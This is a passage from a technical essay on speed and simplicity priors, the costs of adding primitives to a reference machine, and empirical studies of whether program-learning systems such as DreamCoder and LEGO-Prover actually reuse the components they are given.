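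The reply works well when the prior penalizes the time of one average run. If each missed collision takes 20 bits to correct, the shortcut loses its advantage after about 50 of them. If the prior penalizes the summed time instead, the shortcut saves 4,650 bits at every simulated moment. It would take more than 230 missed collisions per moment to outweigh that, which no realistic mixture of 100 spheres would produce.

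Experiments on in-context learning, in which a neural network picks up a task from examples in its input, support the reply's point about diversity. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on pools of related tasks and compared their outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task comes from the training pool, while the general predictor assumes that it is a fresh draw from the distribution behind the pool. Networks trained on small pools behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on large pools behaved like the general one. At intermediate pool sizes, networks first resembled the general predictor and then gradually shifted towards the memorising one with further training.

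Wurgaft and colleagues explain this drift with a formula for the log odds of memorising:

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is, after each predictor's complexity is raised to a fitted power β. The constants γ and α are also fitted. More training on the same tasks favours memorising because it increases the first term, while adding tasks favours generality because it makes the memorising predictor more complex.

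*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the number of tasks while keeping the number of training prompts at 1.2 million, which separates the effect of task diversity from that of the amount of data. More tasks narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and on unseen ones. The theory predicted a crossover near 40 tasks, and in the experiments it occurred between 24 and 48. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on test data rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100. None of these experiments penalized running time, so they don't show how much task diversity would offset a speed penalty.

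### Depth, size and the length of wires

A lookup table built as a circuit is large but shallow, so a penalty on size counts against it much more than a penalty on depth does. For each stored 20-bit input whose answer is yes, 19 AND gates can check that all the bits match, after NOT gates supply the inverted bits. OR gates then combine the results. With 1,000 such inputs this takes about 20,000 gates, but the depth is only 16 because the checks happen in parallel. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the size and adds one to the depth.

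A charge on size therefore penalizes tables much as a charge on description length does, but a charge on depth barely penalizes them. Even a table covering all of the roughly one million inputs has a depth of at most 26, so a charge on depth would favor a table over a rule with a depth of 100, however much data there was. Some rules are shallower than any table, but Hubinger thinks few realistic tasks have such rules.

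The commenter who suggested charging for wire length proposed picking a simple model of physics and giving the most weight to the circuit that produces an answer soonest under that model. The model could be a three-dimensional circuit in which each gate takes a fixed amount of time and space, each wire takes time and space in proportion to its length, and nothing overlaps.

How much this slows a large table depends on the scale. Suppose each stored bit fills one unit of volume and a signal travels one unit per step. A table of all the 20-bit inputs and their answers holds 22 million bits and is about 280 units across, so a lookup takes a few hundred steps. The rule takes 4,096 steps, and the summed charge still selects the table. The commenter also considered the case where heat limits how densely gates can be packed. The number of gates within a given distance then grows only with the square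 of that distance, and access time grows as the square root of the table's size. A lookup in the full table would take about 4,700 steps, and the summed charge would select the rule from about 720,000 cases. That is still far more than the few thousand cases from which a learner might be expected to generalise.

Real hardware shows a similar effect. *Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* argues that access time grows roughly as the cube root of memory size. It reports that computations ran faster with a 128-megabyte table, which fitted in the processor's fast cache, than with an 8-gigabyte table that needed fewer operations, and that the best table size was between the smallest and the largest.

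Charging for wires also changes the choice between circuits that aren't tables. A charge on size alone favours a circuit that saves a single gate, even if it is ten times as deep, whereas a charge on wires and time would normally favour the shallower one. Charging for wires and time should also favour two separate circuits over one tangled circuit of nearly the same size, since short wires are easier to route. The commenter expected such a prior to be better at breaking problems into parts, but called this an untested intuition.

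Simulated evolution offers some indirect support. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) found that networks evolved with a penalty on connections became more modular and adapted faster to new environments than those selected for performance alone. Penalizing the number of connections worked as well as penalizing their length. A direct penalty may not always be necessary. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), selecting networks only for accurate forecasts also reduced connection costs, within the range of modularity that allowed accurate forecasting.

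### Why the training data can't set the exchange rate

A general rule can overtake a lookup table only if each new case adds more to the table's total charge than to the rule's. A charge on description length has this effect unless the charge on time cancels it. A shortcut such as the fixed list of neighbouring spheres is harder to remove because it doesn't grow with the data. It is removed only if the data include cases on which it fails and the penalty for those errors exceeds the charge on the time it saves.

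The exchange rate determines how soon either of these things happens, and we can't infer it from the training data. The table and the rule give the same answers on every training case, so those cases provide no reason to prefer a rate that selects one over a rate that selects the other. We also can't choose the rate by minimising the total charge, because the minimising rate is always zero.

Fixing limits in advance doesn't solve the problem. Filan and colleagues contrast S_Kt with an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk, which requires choosing bounds on description length and running time and is guaranteed to succeed only on sources within those bounds. S_Kt doesn't require bounds, but its exchange rate between description length and running time is a convention, and nothing in a particular dataset shows that it's the right one.

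The difficulty comes from charging separately for program length and running time. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied networks that memorise their training data and only later generalise. Their explanation uses a single measure, the size of the weights a network needs to give confident answers. Memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows and a general solution doesn't, so above a critical dataset size the general solution needs smaller weights. Networks that had already generalised went back to memorising when they were trained further on a much smaller dataset. The theory predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on how strongly training penalises large weights, as long as it penalises them at all. With separate charges for bits and steps, the crossover does depend on the rate charged for time. In the example,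 raising that rate from 0.1 to 1 bit per step moved the crossover from 31 cases to 205.

One could estimate a penalty from a learner's behaviour, as Wurgaft and colleagues did when they fitted β to their networks' predictions. The fitted value fell as they widened the networks, so it depended on the network as well as the task. One could also try several rates and keep the one that does best on cases withheld from training. This would quickly expose a lookup table, but it wouldn't expose the spheres shortcut if the withheld cases came from the same boxes of unmixed spheres. To include mixed spheres, somebody would have to suspect beforehand that mixing mattered.

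## How can a primitive be given a fixed cost, and when does that lead to its reuse?

Designers of a prior can favour a component by adding it to the reference language as a primitive, which leaves the exchange rate unchanged. A program can then call the component with a few bits instead of containing its definition. Adding the primitive changes the reference machine, and a standard theorem limits the effect of such a change.

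### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x on each. The invariance theorem states that some constant c satisfies

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

U can print x by running an interpreter for V on V's shortest program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus a constant, the length of the interpreter. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) treats the constant as the length of an interpreter written in a language such as LISP. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example, and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering once strings are long enough.

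If the interpreters that let two machines run each other's programs take 2,000 bits, and the shortest program for x takes 600,000, changing machines alters the length by at most a third of a percent. But a constant of 2,000 bits could easily reverse the choice between a 60-bit program and a 70-bit one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that if we fix two machines and then study an ever longer sequence, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence first and then pick the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) also warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

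*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that copies an existing universal machine exactly, except that one very short input makes it run a long program of the designer's choice. The new machine is still universal, but the long program's output is now among the simplest strings, because the short input is enough to produce it.

Building a component into the machine adds a primitive, and the invariance theorem limits how much this can shorten programs. If the component's definition takes 500 bits, any program for the new machine also runs on the old one once the definition and a little connecting code are placed before it. The primitive can therefore shorten the best program for a task by only slightly more than 500 bits, however often the program calls it. That is more than enough to change which program is shortest in most close cases, but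 a component with a 40-bit definition can't make up for a 100-bit difference.

Such savings matter little for forecasting. Sterkenburg considers a predictor that mixes many programs and loses −log q bits whenever it gave probability q to the symbol that came next. On any sequence, it loses at most −log w bits more than a program whose prior weight is w. A primitive that shortens that program by 80 bits lowers this bound by 80 bits in total, which is negligible over millions of symbols. But the same 80 bits multiply the program's odds against a rival by 2^80, which matters a lot for determining which program is favored.

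The theorem covers only description length. For running time, Filan and colleagues assume that a universal machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase, which is a much looser limit. If the simulation squares the running time, 2^30 steps become 2^60, and the Kt cost rises by 30 bits in addition to the interpreter's length. The increase is larger for slower programs, so a speed prior depends on the reference machine even more than a simplicity prior does.

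### What a call costs in bits

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, so one can add a primitive by assigning it a code. A primitive with probability p has a code of about −log₂ p bits. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than one, those of the other instructions have to shrink. If they all shrink in proportion, the code for each of the other instructions gets longer by −log₂(1 − p) bits.

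| Probability of the new instruction | Bits per call | Extra bits for every other instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.415 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 1/256 | 8 | 0.0056 |

At p = 1/16, a program of 100 ordinary instructions that never calls the component grows by 9.3 bits, which lowers its weight by a factor of about 635. A program that does call it saves the code that the call replaces, but its other instructions also get longer. If one call replaces 150 bits of code, the program gets shorter only if it has fewer than about 1,570 other instructions. At p = 1/256 the call takes twice as many bits, but the limit rises to about 25,000. A component that programs rarely need should therefore take a fairly large number of bits to call.

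In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s that appeared online in 2013, Solomonoff (2013) gives an example in which a learner sees lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and looks for a program that produces the last number from the rest. Programs are written with seven symbols, three for the inputs and four for arithmetic operations. If all seven are equally likely, each takes 2.81 bits, and the program "first input, second input, add" takes 8.4 bits, while writing out the answer as a binary number takes 16. Adding an eighth equally likely symbol would lengthen the program to 9 bits, even though the program doesn't use it.

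The penalties on different symbols needn't stay equal, and each can depend on the symbol's context. After many examples of this kind, the learner learns that almost every program starts with the first input and then the second, so the penalties on those two symbols fall nearly to zero. It can also learn that the arithmetic sign in the example predicts which operation the program needs, which makes the penalty on the last symbol small as well.

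Solomonoff bases a learning system on this in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. The system updates its "guiding probability distribution" to raise the probability of functions that earlier solutions used often, and it learns the contexts in which each one applies. In the simplest version, a function's probability is proportional to one plus the number of times it has occurred. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) implemented updates of this kind for programs in Scheme, a dialect of LISP.

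Such code lengths depend on how often earlier solutions used a routine, so a carelessly written routine that many solutions share gets a shorter code than a verified one that none has called. Someone who wants the prior to favour the verified routine has to set its code length by hand. Solomonoff calls programming functions directly into the reference language "Brain Surgery". He would usually simplify the training problems or give hints instead, though he regards the choice of machine as a legitimate way to supply prior knowledge. Sterkenburg notes that many see this freedom to choose the machine as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. A designer can use the freedom to promote a trusted component, but the preference then comes from the designer and not from simplicity.

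The number of components that can have short codes at once is also limited. Sixteen components at 4 bits each leave no probability for ordinary instructions. If a library of 1,024 equally likely components gets half the probability and ordinary instructions get the other half, each library call takes 11 bits and each ordinary instruction becomes one bit longer. A designer can reduce this overhead by starting every program with one bit that indicates whether it uses the library. Programs that don't use it are then only one bit longer in total, instead of one bit longer per instruction.

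### Conceptual jump size

A shorter call to a primitive also makes programs that use it easier to find. Ray Solomonoff measured the difficulty of finding a solution by T/P, where P is the probability that the learner's language gives to the solution and T is the time needed to generate and test it. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* quotes his explanation that he named this ratio "conceptual jump size" by analogy with human problem solving. He represented a concept as a "macro", a string of computer instructions.

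If the solution has L bits, P is 2^−L, so

log₂(T/P) = L + log₂ T

This is the Kt cost. A Levin search finds the solution within 2T/P, where T is the time it takes to test the solution and P is its probability, so each bit that a primitive saves halves the bound. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a solution takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10^−16, or about 53 bits. The search would take more than 300 years. Halving the description raises the probability to 10^−8 and cuts the search to under two minutes. But the other instructions now take more bits to encode, so the 100-instruction program that never calls the component would take about 635 times as long to find.

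*Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002) divides search time among programs as Levin's method does, so a program is allowed more time to finish if its call to a primitive adds few bits to its length. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) studies Levin's guarantees with large language models in place of universal Turing machines. There, training would determine how many bits a call adds, and a designer could change that number only indirectly.

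### Oracle gates

In a circuit, the counterpart of a primitive is an oracle gate, a single gate that computes some chosen function of its inputs. For example, checking whether eight bits contain an odd number of ones takes seven XOR gates, so doing this for three separate groups of eight bits takes 21. If the language includes an oracle gate for this function and counts it as one gate, the same task takes only three gates.

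A program stores a definition only once, so a primitive can't save it much more than the length of that definition. A plain circuit needs a new copy of the gates for every use, so replacing seven XOR gates with one oracle gate saves six gates each time, and the total saving has no upper limit. If the prior also counts wiring, the oracle gate lengthens the circuit's description even when the gate itself has no penalty. In a circuit with about 1,000 signals, specifying where an input comes from takes about ten bits, so the oracle gate's eight inputs take about 80 bits, while the 14 inputs of the seven XOR gates take about 140.

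How to count the gate itself is a matter of convention. A designer could count it as seven gates, the number it replaces, or as one, or as none. The same choice arises in measuring a program's running time.

### Four ways to charge for the time of a call

A prior can penalize a call for every step the component takes. Making the component a primitive then shortens the program but doesn't reduce its time penalty, because a program with its own copy of the component would run for just as long. The prior can also ignore the time spent in calls, so that a million calls in a loop add no more time penalty than one. A fixed penalty per call discourages large numbers of calls, but it is the same for a list of ten items as for a list of ten million, so it favors programs that pack as much work as possible into each call. If the penalty is instead a fixed fraction of the actual steps, it still grows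 with harder inputs and extra calls.

Real computers offer some precedent for giving a primitive a small time penalty. A processor multiplies two numbers in a few cycles, while a program using additions and shifts would need many more. The small penalty there reflects faster hardware. A designer who assigns a small penalty to a slow component has no such justification, and no counterpart of the invariance theorem limits the effect. Making a component a primitive reduces the length penalty by roughly the number of bits in its definition, but a fixed time penalty can leave a billion steps uncounted.

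### When reuse wins

To use a component, a program needs the call and usually an adapter, which is code that puts the inputs into the form the component expects and converts its answer into the form that the program needs. The alternative is a purpose-built replacement that does only what this particular task requires. With a linear charge of r bits per step, reuse wins if

call bits + adapter bits + r × charged steps < replacement bits + r × replacement steps

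For example, let the call cost 8 bits and the adapter 60, and let the component take 10,000 steps because it handles many cases that the task never needs. The replacement takes 150 bits and 500 steps. If the prior charges time in full and the adapter's own steps are too few to matter, reuse wins when

68 + 10,000r < 150 + 500r

which means that r must be below 82/9,500, or about 0.0086 bits per step. The table compares this with the other ways of charging.

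| Charge for the component's time | Total charge for reuse, in bits | Rates at which reuse wins |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 68 + 10,000r | Below about 0.0086 |
| Discount to one tenth | 68 + 1,000r | Below 0.164 |
| Flat fee of 100 steps | 68 + 100r | All |
| Nothing | 68 | All |

At 0.01 bits per step, reuse totals 168 bits under the full charge and the replacement totals 155, so the replacement wins by a factor of about 8,000. The flat fee lowers the total for reuse to 69 bits, so reuse wins instead. Reuse wins at every rate if the flat fee is no higher than the replacement's 500 steps. With a fee of 2,000 steps, reuse would win only below about 0.055 bits per step.

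The example assumes one call per run. If a loop calls the component ten times and would also run its replacement ten times, the difference in time grows tenfold, but the code stays the same length. Under a full charge, the limit drops to 0.00086 bits per step. Summing the time over 1,000 training cases instead of charging for one average run lowers the limit by another factor of 1,000. Components that a program uses heavily are thus the most likely to be replaced under a full linear charge.

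A logarithmic time penalty counts far less against slow components. Under S_Kt, the component and its adapter score 68 + log₂ 10,000, or about 81 bits, while the replacement scores about 159. Being twenty times slower adds only 4.3 bits, so the choice depends almost entirely on description length.

The component can compete here only because it is a primitive. If a program had to include its definition, and that took 500 bits, the program would be both longer and slower than one with the replacement, and would lose at every exchange rate. Even as a primitive, the component still needs the adapter, so if the call itself added no bits and no running time, a replacement of 40 bits and 500 steps would still win at any rate below 0.04. The components most likely to be reused are therefore long to define, hard to replace and easy to connect.

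### What an underpriced primitive invites

If the penalty for a component is low enough, programs will use it for work unrelated to its purpose. A majority gate outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. Engineers might use one to take a vote among three sensors, so that one faulty sensor can't change the result. But if one input is always 0, the gate computes the AND of the other two, and if one input is always 1, it computes their OR. Suppose a prior counts each majority gate as half a gate, to encourage voting, and every other gate as one. A circuit with 1,000 AND and OR gates can then halve its penalty by replacing them all with majority gates, even though none of them would be used for voting.

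If the component is itself an interpreter, a fixed cost can effectively remove the charge on time. Section 2 compared program A, which has 200 bits and takes 2^30 steps, with program B, which has 230 bits, takes 2^12 steps and relies on a trusted component. At 0.001 bits per step, B's total is about 234 bits and A's is over a million. Suppose a verified interpreter is now available, and each call adds 8 bits and is charged as a flat 100 steps. If A runs its own code through the interpreter, its total falls to about 208 bits, which makes it about 70 million times as probable as B under the prior. Any program can avoid the charge on time in the same way. A also now calls a verified component, but the code that does the actual work is as unverified as before.

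Few trusted components are complete interpreters, but many, such as a verified solver for logical formulas, accept inputs that can express a great deal of unrelated work. A program that has to find 30 yes-or-no values satisfying some condition might have to try a billion combinations. Writing the condition as a formula and passing it to the solver may take only a few thousand steps, and the solver adds the same fixed cost however long it searches. The solver still answers each formula correctly, but untrusted code chose the formulas, and the prior no longer limits how much searching a program does.

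A discount is safer because the component's running time still adds to the total. How much safer depends on how efficiently the component can do other work. If an interpreter takes ten steps to simulate one, a discount to one fifth makes the charge for a simulated step twice that for an ordinary one, so a program can't reduce its time charge by using the interpreter. A discount to one twentieth makes the charge for a simulated step half that for an ordinary one. Program A's total would fall to about half a million bits, which is still far more than B's. In general, routing computation through a component reduces the time charge only if the fraction charged times the slowdown is less than one. However, the slowdown varies with the task. It can be below one for a solver that is faster than a program's own search, and then any discount makes the charge for using the solver lower than the charge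 for the search.

These problems matter for some AI safety proposals, such as giving a learner a primitive that evaluates candidate programs and carries a reduced penalty, or a frozen model of a person to use as a component. The more such a component can do, the more ways programs can use it that its designers didn't intend.

### Three tests of reuse

To say that a program "reuses a trusted component" can mean up to three things, and each needs its own test:

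- The program calls the component.
- The component receives the kind of inputs that people trusted it to handle.
- The rest of the program uses the output for what it means.

Using fewer bits to encode a call to a component directly favors programs that make the call, and it favors correct and incorrect uses equally. Suppose two programs each call the component once, one correctly and one incorrectly. If the call takes four fewer bits, both programs become 16 times more probable relative to programs that don't call the component, but the odds between the two stay the same.

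Proper use can even be at a disadvantage, because it may need a longer adapter. Consider a sorting routine with a proof that covers lists of up to 1,000 items. A program that uses it properly checks the length of each list before calling the routine. Suppose this check adds 15 bits to the program. If no list in the training data is longer than 1,000 items, the check never changes an answer, and a simplicity prior favours leaving it out by 32,768 to 1. Assigning fewer bits to the call doesn't change that ratio, because both programs include the call. The designer could build the check into the primitive, so that every call performs it and no program can be made shorter by omitting it. This would help with any condition that the primitive can check itself, but not with a condition such as a weight being in kilograms, because the unit can't be determined from the number alone.

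Misuse of the output is harder to guard against. Suppose a calendar routine correctly gives the number of days in February for any year from 1 onwards, under the rules of the modern calendar extended backwards. Another program that has to test whether a whole number is divisible by four can pass the number to the routine as a year and answer yes if the result is 29. This works for every number from 1 to 99 but fails at 100, because the year 100 is not a leap year under those rules. The routine's output is correct even then, and 100 is within the range of inputs that people trusted it to handle.

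Whether a prior selects this trick can depend on how many bits the call takes. Suppose the adapter takes 12 bits and an ordinary divisibility test takes 18, and ignore running times and the small increase in the length of other instructions. If the call takes 8 bits, the trick takes 20 and the prior favors the ordinary test. If the call takes 4 bits, the trick takes 16 and the prior gives it four times the weight of the ordinary test. The shorter call has then led the program to reuse a trusted component for the wrong purpose. If the training data include enough numbers like 100, the penalty for the trick's errors will exceed the two bits it saves, and the ordinary test will be selected again.

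Context-dependent code lengths of the kind that Solomonoff describes might discourage some of this, because a call to the calendar routine would take few bits next to code that handles dates and many bits elsewhere. But the context in his scheme consists of the problem and the symbols that precede the call, so a program could include a few date-handling instructions just to shorten the call, if they take fewer bits than they save. As long as the code lengths come from probabilities, making a call and ignoring the answer never shortens a program, because a probability p is never greater than one and −log₂ p is therefore never negative. If a designer gave each call a negative length instead, the best program might call the component again and again without using any of its answers.

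## Do program-learning systems reuse the components they are given or have built?

By the previous section's condition, reuse wins when a call and its adapter add a smaller penalty than a purpose-built replacement. Systems that write explicit programs are good for testing this because anyone can read the programs and count the calls. Some of these systems penalize description length directly, while others prompt a language model to write reusable code, with no guarantee that it will call that code again. The counts differ greatly between the two kinds.

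### Extending old code or starting afresh

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes Schmidhuber's 2002 learner, which works through a sequence of tasks by Levin search. When it finds a program that solves the current task, it freezes that program so that nothing can overwrite it. Later programs can call the frozen code or run an edited copy of it.

For each new task, the system splits its search time in half. One half goes to programs that add instructions to the end of the most recent successful program. The system tests these only on the new task, because on the earlier tasks the old program finishes without reading the added instructions. The other half goes to programs written from scratch, which have to solve every task so far. If neither half succeeds, the time limit doubles. Splitting the time and doubling the limit each slow the search by at most a factor of two.

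To call older frozen code, a new program must contain instructions that compute the old program's starting address and jump to it. These instructions tend to take more bits when there are more programs to choose from, so Schmidhuber expects useful old code to become harder to find and call as the store grows.

He tested the system on 60 tasks. The first 30 were to print n ones followed by n twos, for n up to 30. The other 30 were Towers of Hanoi puzzles with up to 30 disks. In these, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 30-disk puzzle takes more than a billion moves.

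On the printing tasks, the system kept extending one program, which became long and clumsy but solved the first five. At the sixth, starting afresh was faster, and the search found a recursive program of five instructions. That program solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. Two or three days later, the system had a general program for the Towers of Hanoi. Without the printing tasks, a week of search had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks.

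The Hanoi program begins with three instructions that raise the probability of every instruction in the printing program, several of which are useful for any recursion. It doesn't call the printing program itself, which wouldn't help move disks. By Schmidhuber's figures, the three opening instructions take about 8.4 bits and make the other seven about 19 bits shorter, a net saving of about 11 bits. He estimates a resulting speed-up of roughly a thousandfold.

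The system therefore reused whole programs only on larger instances of the task they already solved. It carried over information between the two kinds of task about which instructions tend to be useful, much as Solomonoff's guiding distribution does. Schmidhuber chose the order of the tasks and raised the probabilities of some task-specific instructions by hand, and he warns that a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

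### Growing a library by compression

Library learning stores the parts that several solutions share instead of whole solutions. The best-known system of this kind is the one that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built around a cycle of three steps:

1. In the waking step, the system searches for programs that solve the training tasks. A neural network decides which candidates to try first, and the system keeps up to five solutions per task.
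2. In the abstraction step, it rewrites those solutions into equivalent forms and looks for fragments that they share. It adds a fragment to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. In the dreaming step, it trains the neural network on old tasks and on invented ones, which it makes by sampling random programs from the library.

The second step applies the minimum description length principle, with the library as the hypothesis and the solutions as the data. Suppose a fragment takes 300 bits to write, each call takes 12 bits, and giving the fragment a name in the library takes 10 bits once. If the solutions need the fragment k times, they spend 300k bits on it without a library. With one, the total is

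300 + 10 + 12k

The library is shorter if 288k is greater than 310, so two uses are enough.

| Uses | Without the library | With the library | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 322 | −22 |
| 2 | 600 | 334 | 266 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 370 | 1,130 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 550 | 5,450 |

Short fragments need more uses to save bits overall. A 20-bit fragment saves only eight bits per call and takes 30 bits to define and name, so it must be called at least four times. Once a fragment is in the library, later programs don't have to define it again, so a program that calls the longer fragment just once saves 288 bits. A primitive that people supply has this advantage from the start.

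Rewriting the solutions exposes shared fragments that would otherwise look different. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. As first found, each program contains its own recursion. After rewriting, both contain a general routine that applies a function to every element, and the system adds this routine to its library. This example has about 10^14 possible rewrites, which the system stores in a structure with about a million nodes.

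*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster method called Stitch. It calculates the saving more precisely by accounting for the arguments that each call has to supply. Each use saves the bits of the shared code, minus the bits needed to make the call and pass each argument. A fragment that uses one argument in several places saves more, because the caller writes that argument only once. In one of the paper's examples, three programs each contain an expression of the form 3 + a × b. If every symbol counts as one and nothing else adds to the total, each call replaces three symbols (3, + and ×) with one, so the three calls save six symbols. The definition takes five, including the places for a and b, so the library saves one symbol overall.

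Stitch starts from a blank fragment and fills it in piece by piece. Each addition can only reduce the number of places where the fragment fits, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save, and it drops the fragment if one it has already found saves more. It ran 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries of similar quality.

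Stitch's weakness is that it compares the text of programs rather than what they do. Doubling a number might appear as 2 × 8 in one program, as 7 × 2 in another, and as a shift of binary digits in a third. Stitch alone doesn't recognise these as the same operation, though Bowers and colleagues show how to combine it with rewriting. A learner that compresses by matching text could therefore keep an improvised version of a verified routine, even when calling the routine would take fewer bits.

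DreamCoder's libraries helped it solve tasks it had not seen. Before learning, it solved 3.7 per cent of 108 held-out text-editing problems within ten minutes, and afterwards it solved 79.6 per cent. Ellis and colleagues found that DreamCoder also solved more held-out problems than versions that put whole solutions into the library without compressing them.

On lists, it learned to sort with five calls to library routines. Written in the original primitives, the same program takes 32 calls, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years. The program finds the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It scans the list for each one, so its running time grows at least as the square of the list's length, and standard sorting routines are much faster on long lists. The library's objective penalizes description length but not the running time of the finished programs.

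### Lemmas that appear in one proof

*LILO* (2023) used a language model for part of the search but kept an explicit compression step, and had the model write documentation for each new function. Other systems asked the language model itself to write reusable functions. LEGO-Prover, for example, translates English proofs into formal proofs that the proof checker Isabelle can verify. One part of it writes proofs using lemmas retrieved from a library, while another proves new lemmas and tries to generalize old ones. Its developers reported better accuracy than earlier systems and credited the library for the improvement.

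In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked LEGO-Prover's logs for reuse of the lemmas it had learned. It had learned over 20,000, and 1,233 of them were in view when it wrote its successful proofs. Exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. A search for the lemmas' names alone found six reuses. The researchers also reran TroVE, a system that writes Python functions for mathematics problems. Its final libraries contained 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused two of these functions, a test for primes and a test for perfect squares, three times.

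Isabelle had verified every lemma in LEGO-Prover's library, so the model could rely on them, but it almost always wrote its own steps. LEGO-Prover accepts any proof that Isabelle verifies, regardless of length, so it doesn't penalise rewriting a lemma that the model could have called. Its logs are therefore evidence of how language models use a library, but only weak evidence of what a simplicity prior would select.

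To find the source of the gains, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues disabled sharing between problems. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when each problem had its own library, though they had the resources to test only 12 problems. When TroVE could no longer import functions but still had 15 attempts per question, its accuracy rose on three of the four subjects tested. They attribute most of the gains to retrying failed steps in LEGO-Prover and to majority voting over many attempts in TroVE.

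The model might also reuse an old lemma by adapting it instead of copying it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring what share of a lemma's words one would have to delete or replace to match it to part of a proof. Lemmas that the model was shown resembled its proofs more closely than other lemmas from the same library, so it did use them. But the difference disappeared for lemmas that resembled two proofs. Retrieval was part of the problem, because for some tasks the system retrieved only lemmas that it never retrieved for another task.

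In the same study, one LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler baseline that translates the proof directly. With the reasoning model o3-mini, it used 14 times as much. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Model and share of the test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
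| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover leads when both systems get the same number of attempts, but its advantage vanishes when they get the same budget. The samples for those models are small, so the exact differences mean little.

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) found the same for TroVE. The original comparison reported that a plain baseline solved 12 per cent of the problems and TroVE solved 22 per cent. With 15 attempts per question, the baseline solved 24 per cent. In 2026, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues found in *Is This LLM Library Learning?* that many library-learning papers fail to correct for differences in compute.

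### What newer systems reuse

Some later systems address these criticisms. *DreamProver* (2026) cites the negative findings on LEGO-Prover and describes a system that keeps merging and pruning its lemmas so that the remaining ones are general enough for future theorems. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) plots accuracy against the amount of computation used and reports an advantage at every level tested. That answers the objection about computation, but a better score with equal computation doesn't by itself show that reuse caused the improvement.

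Systems often reuse components when tasks repeat. *FlowEvo* (2026) tested an agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in which the same types recur with different details. The agent directly reused a stored skill 101 times in 134 episodes, and allowing reuse raised its success rate from 38.8 to 80.6 per cent. In *LAGO* (2026), between 79 and 86 per cent of the routines that carried out the work came from the library. The paper cautions that this figure measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helped. Retrieval is weaker evidence than a call by the three tests in the previous section, because an agent can retrieve a routine and then ignore it.

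A few components also account for much of the use. *SEAR* (2026) studied agents that write programs for robots, and found that the final programs imported only 16 to 21 per cent of the available skill modules. The most popular tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68 per cent of all uses. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) found that the top tenth of reused tools accounted for 48 per cent of later calls for the model Opus and 83 per cent for GPT-6 Sol.

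A simplicity prior would not keep such large libraries. In the example above, storing a 300-bit fragment that only one program uses makes the total 22 bits longer. Unused entries also take up code space, which makes all the other instructions slightly longer.

### Compressing old solutions and solving new tasks

A library can compress the solutions it came from and still be useless for the next task. In the sum, k counts only past uses. If all 20 uses of a fragment come from near copies of one task, the library still saves 5,450 bits, but the fragment may never be useful again. Testing whether a library helps with new tasks requires tasks that contributed nothing to it.

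*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) made this comparison with agents that control simulated robots. A library drawn from ten tasks raised successes on ten new tasks in the same benchmark from 65 to 80 out of 200. On two other benchmarks, the same library raised successes from 45 to 48 out of 60 and from 22 to 24 out of 100, but these differences could be due to chance. On the last benchmark, a library drawn from other tasks in that benchmark led to 33 successes out of 100. The components helped mainly on tasks similar to those they came from.

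Some of the agents could see the benchmark's success criteria while building their library, which gave them a lead of 14.2 percentage points on the tasks they learned from. But on the ten new tasks, agents succeeded 71 times with that library, compared with 80 times with a library built without seeing the criteria. Choosing a library by performance on the original tasks would therefore have meant picking the one that transferred less well.

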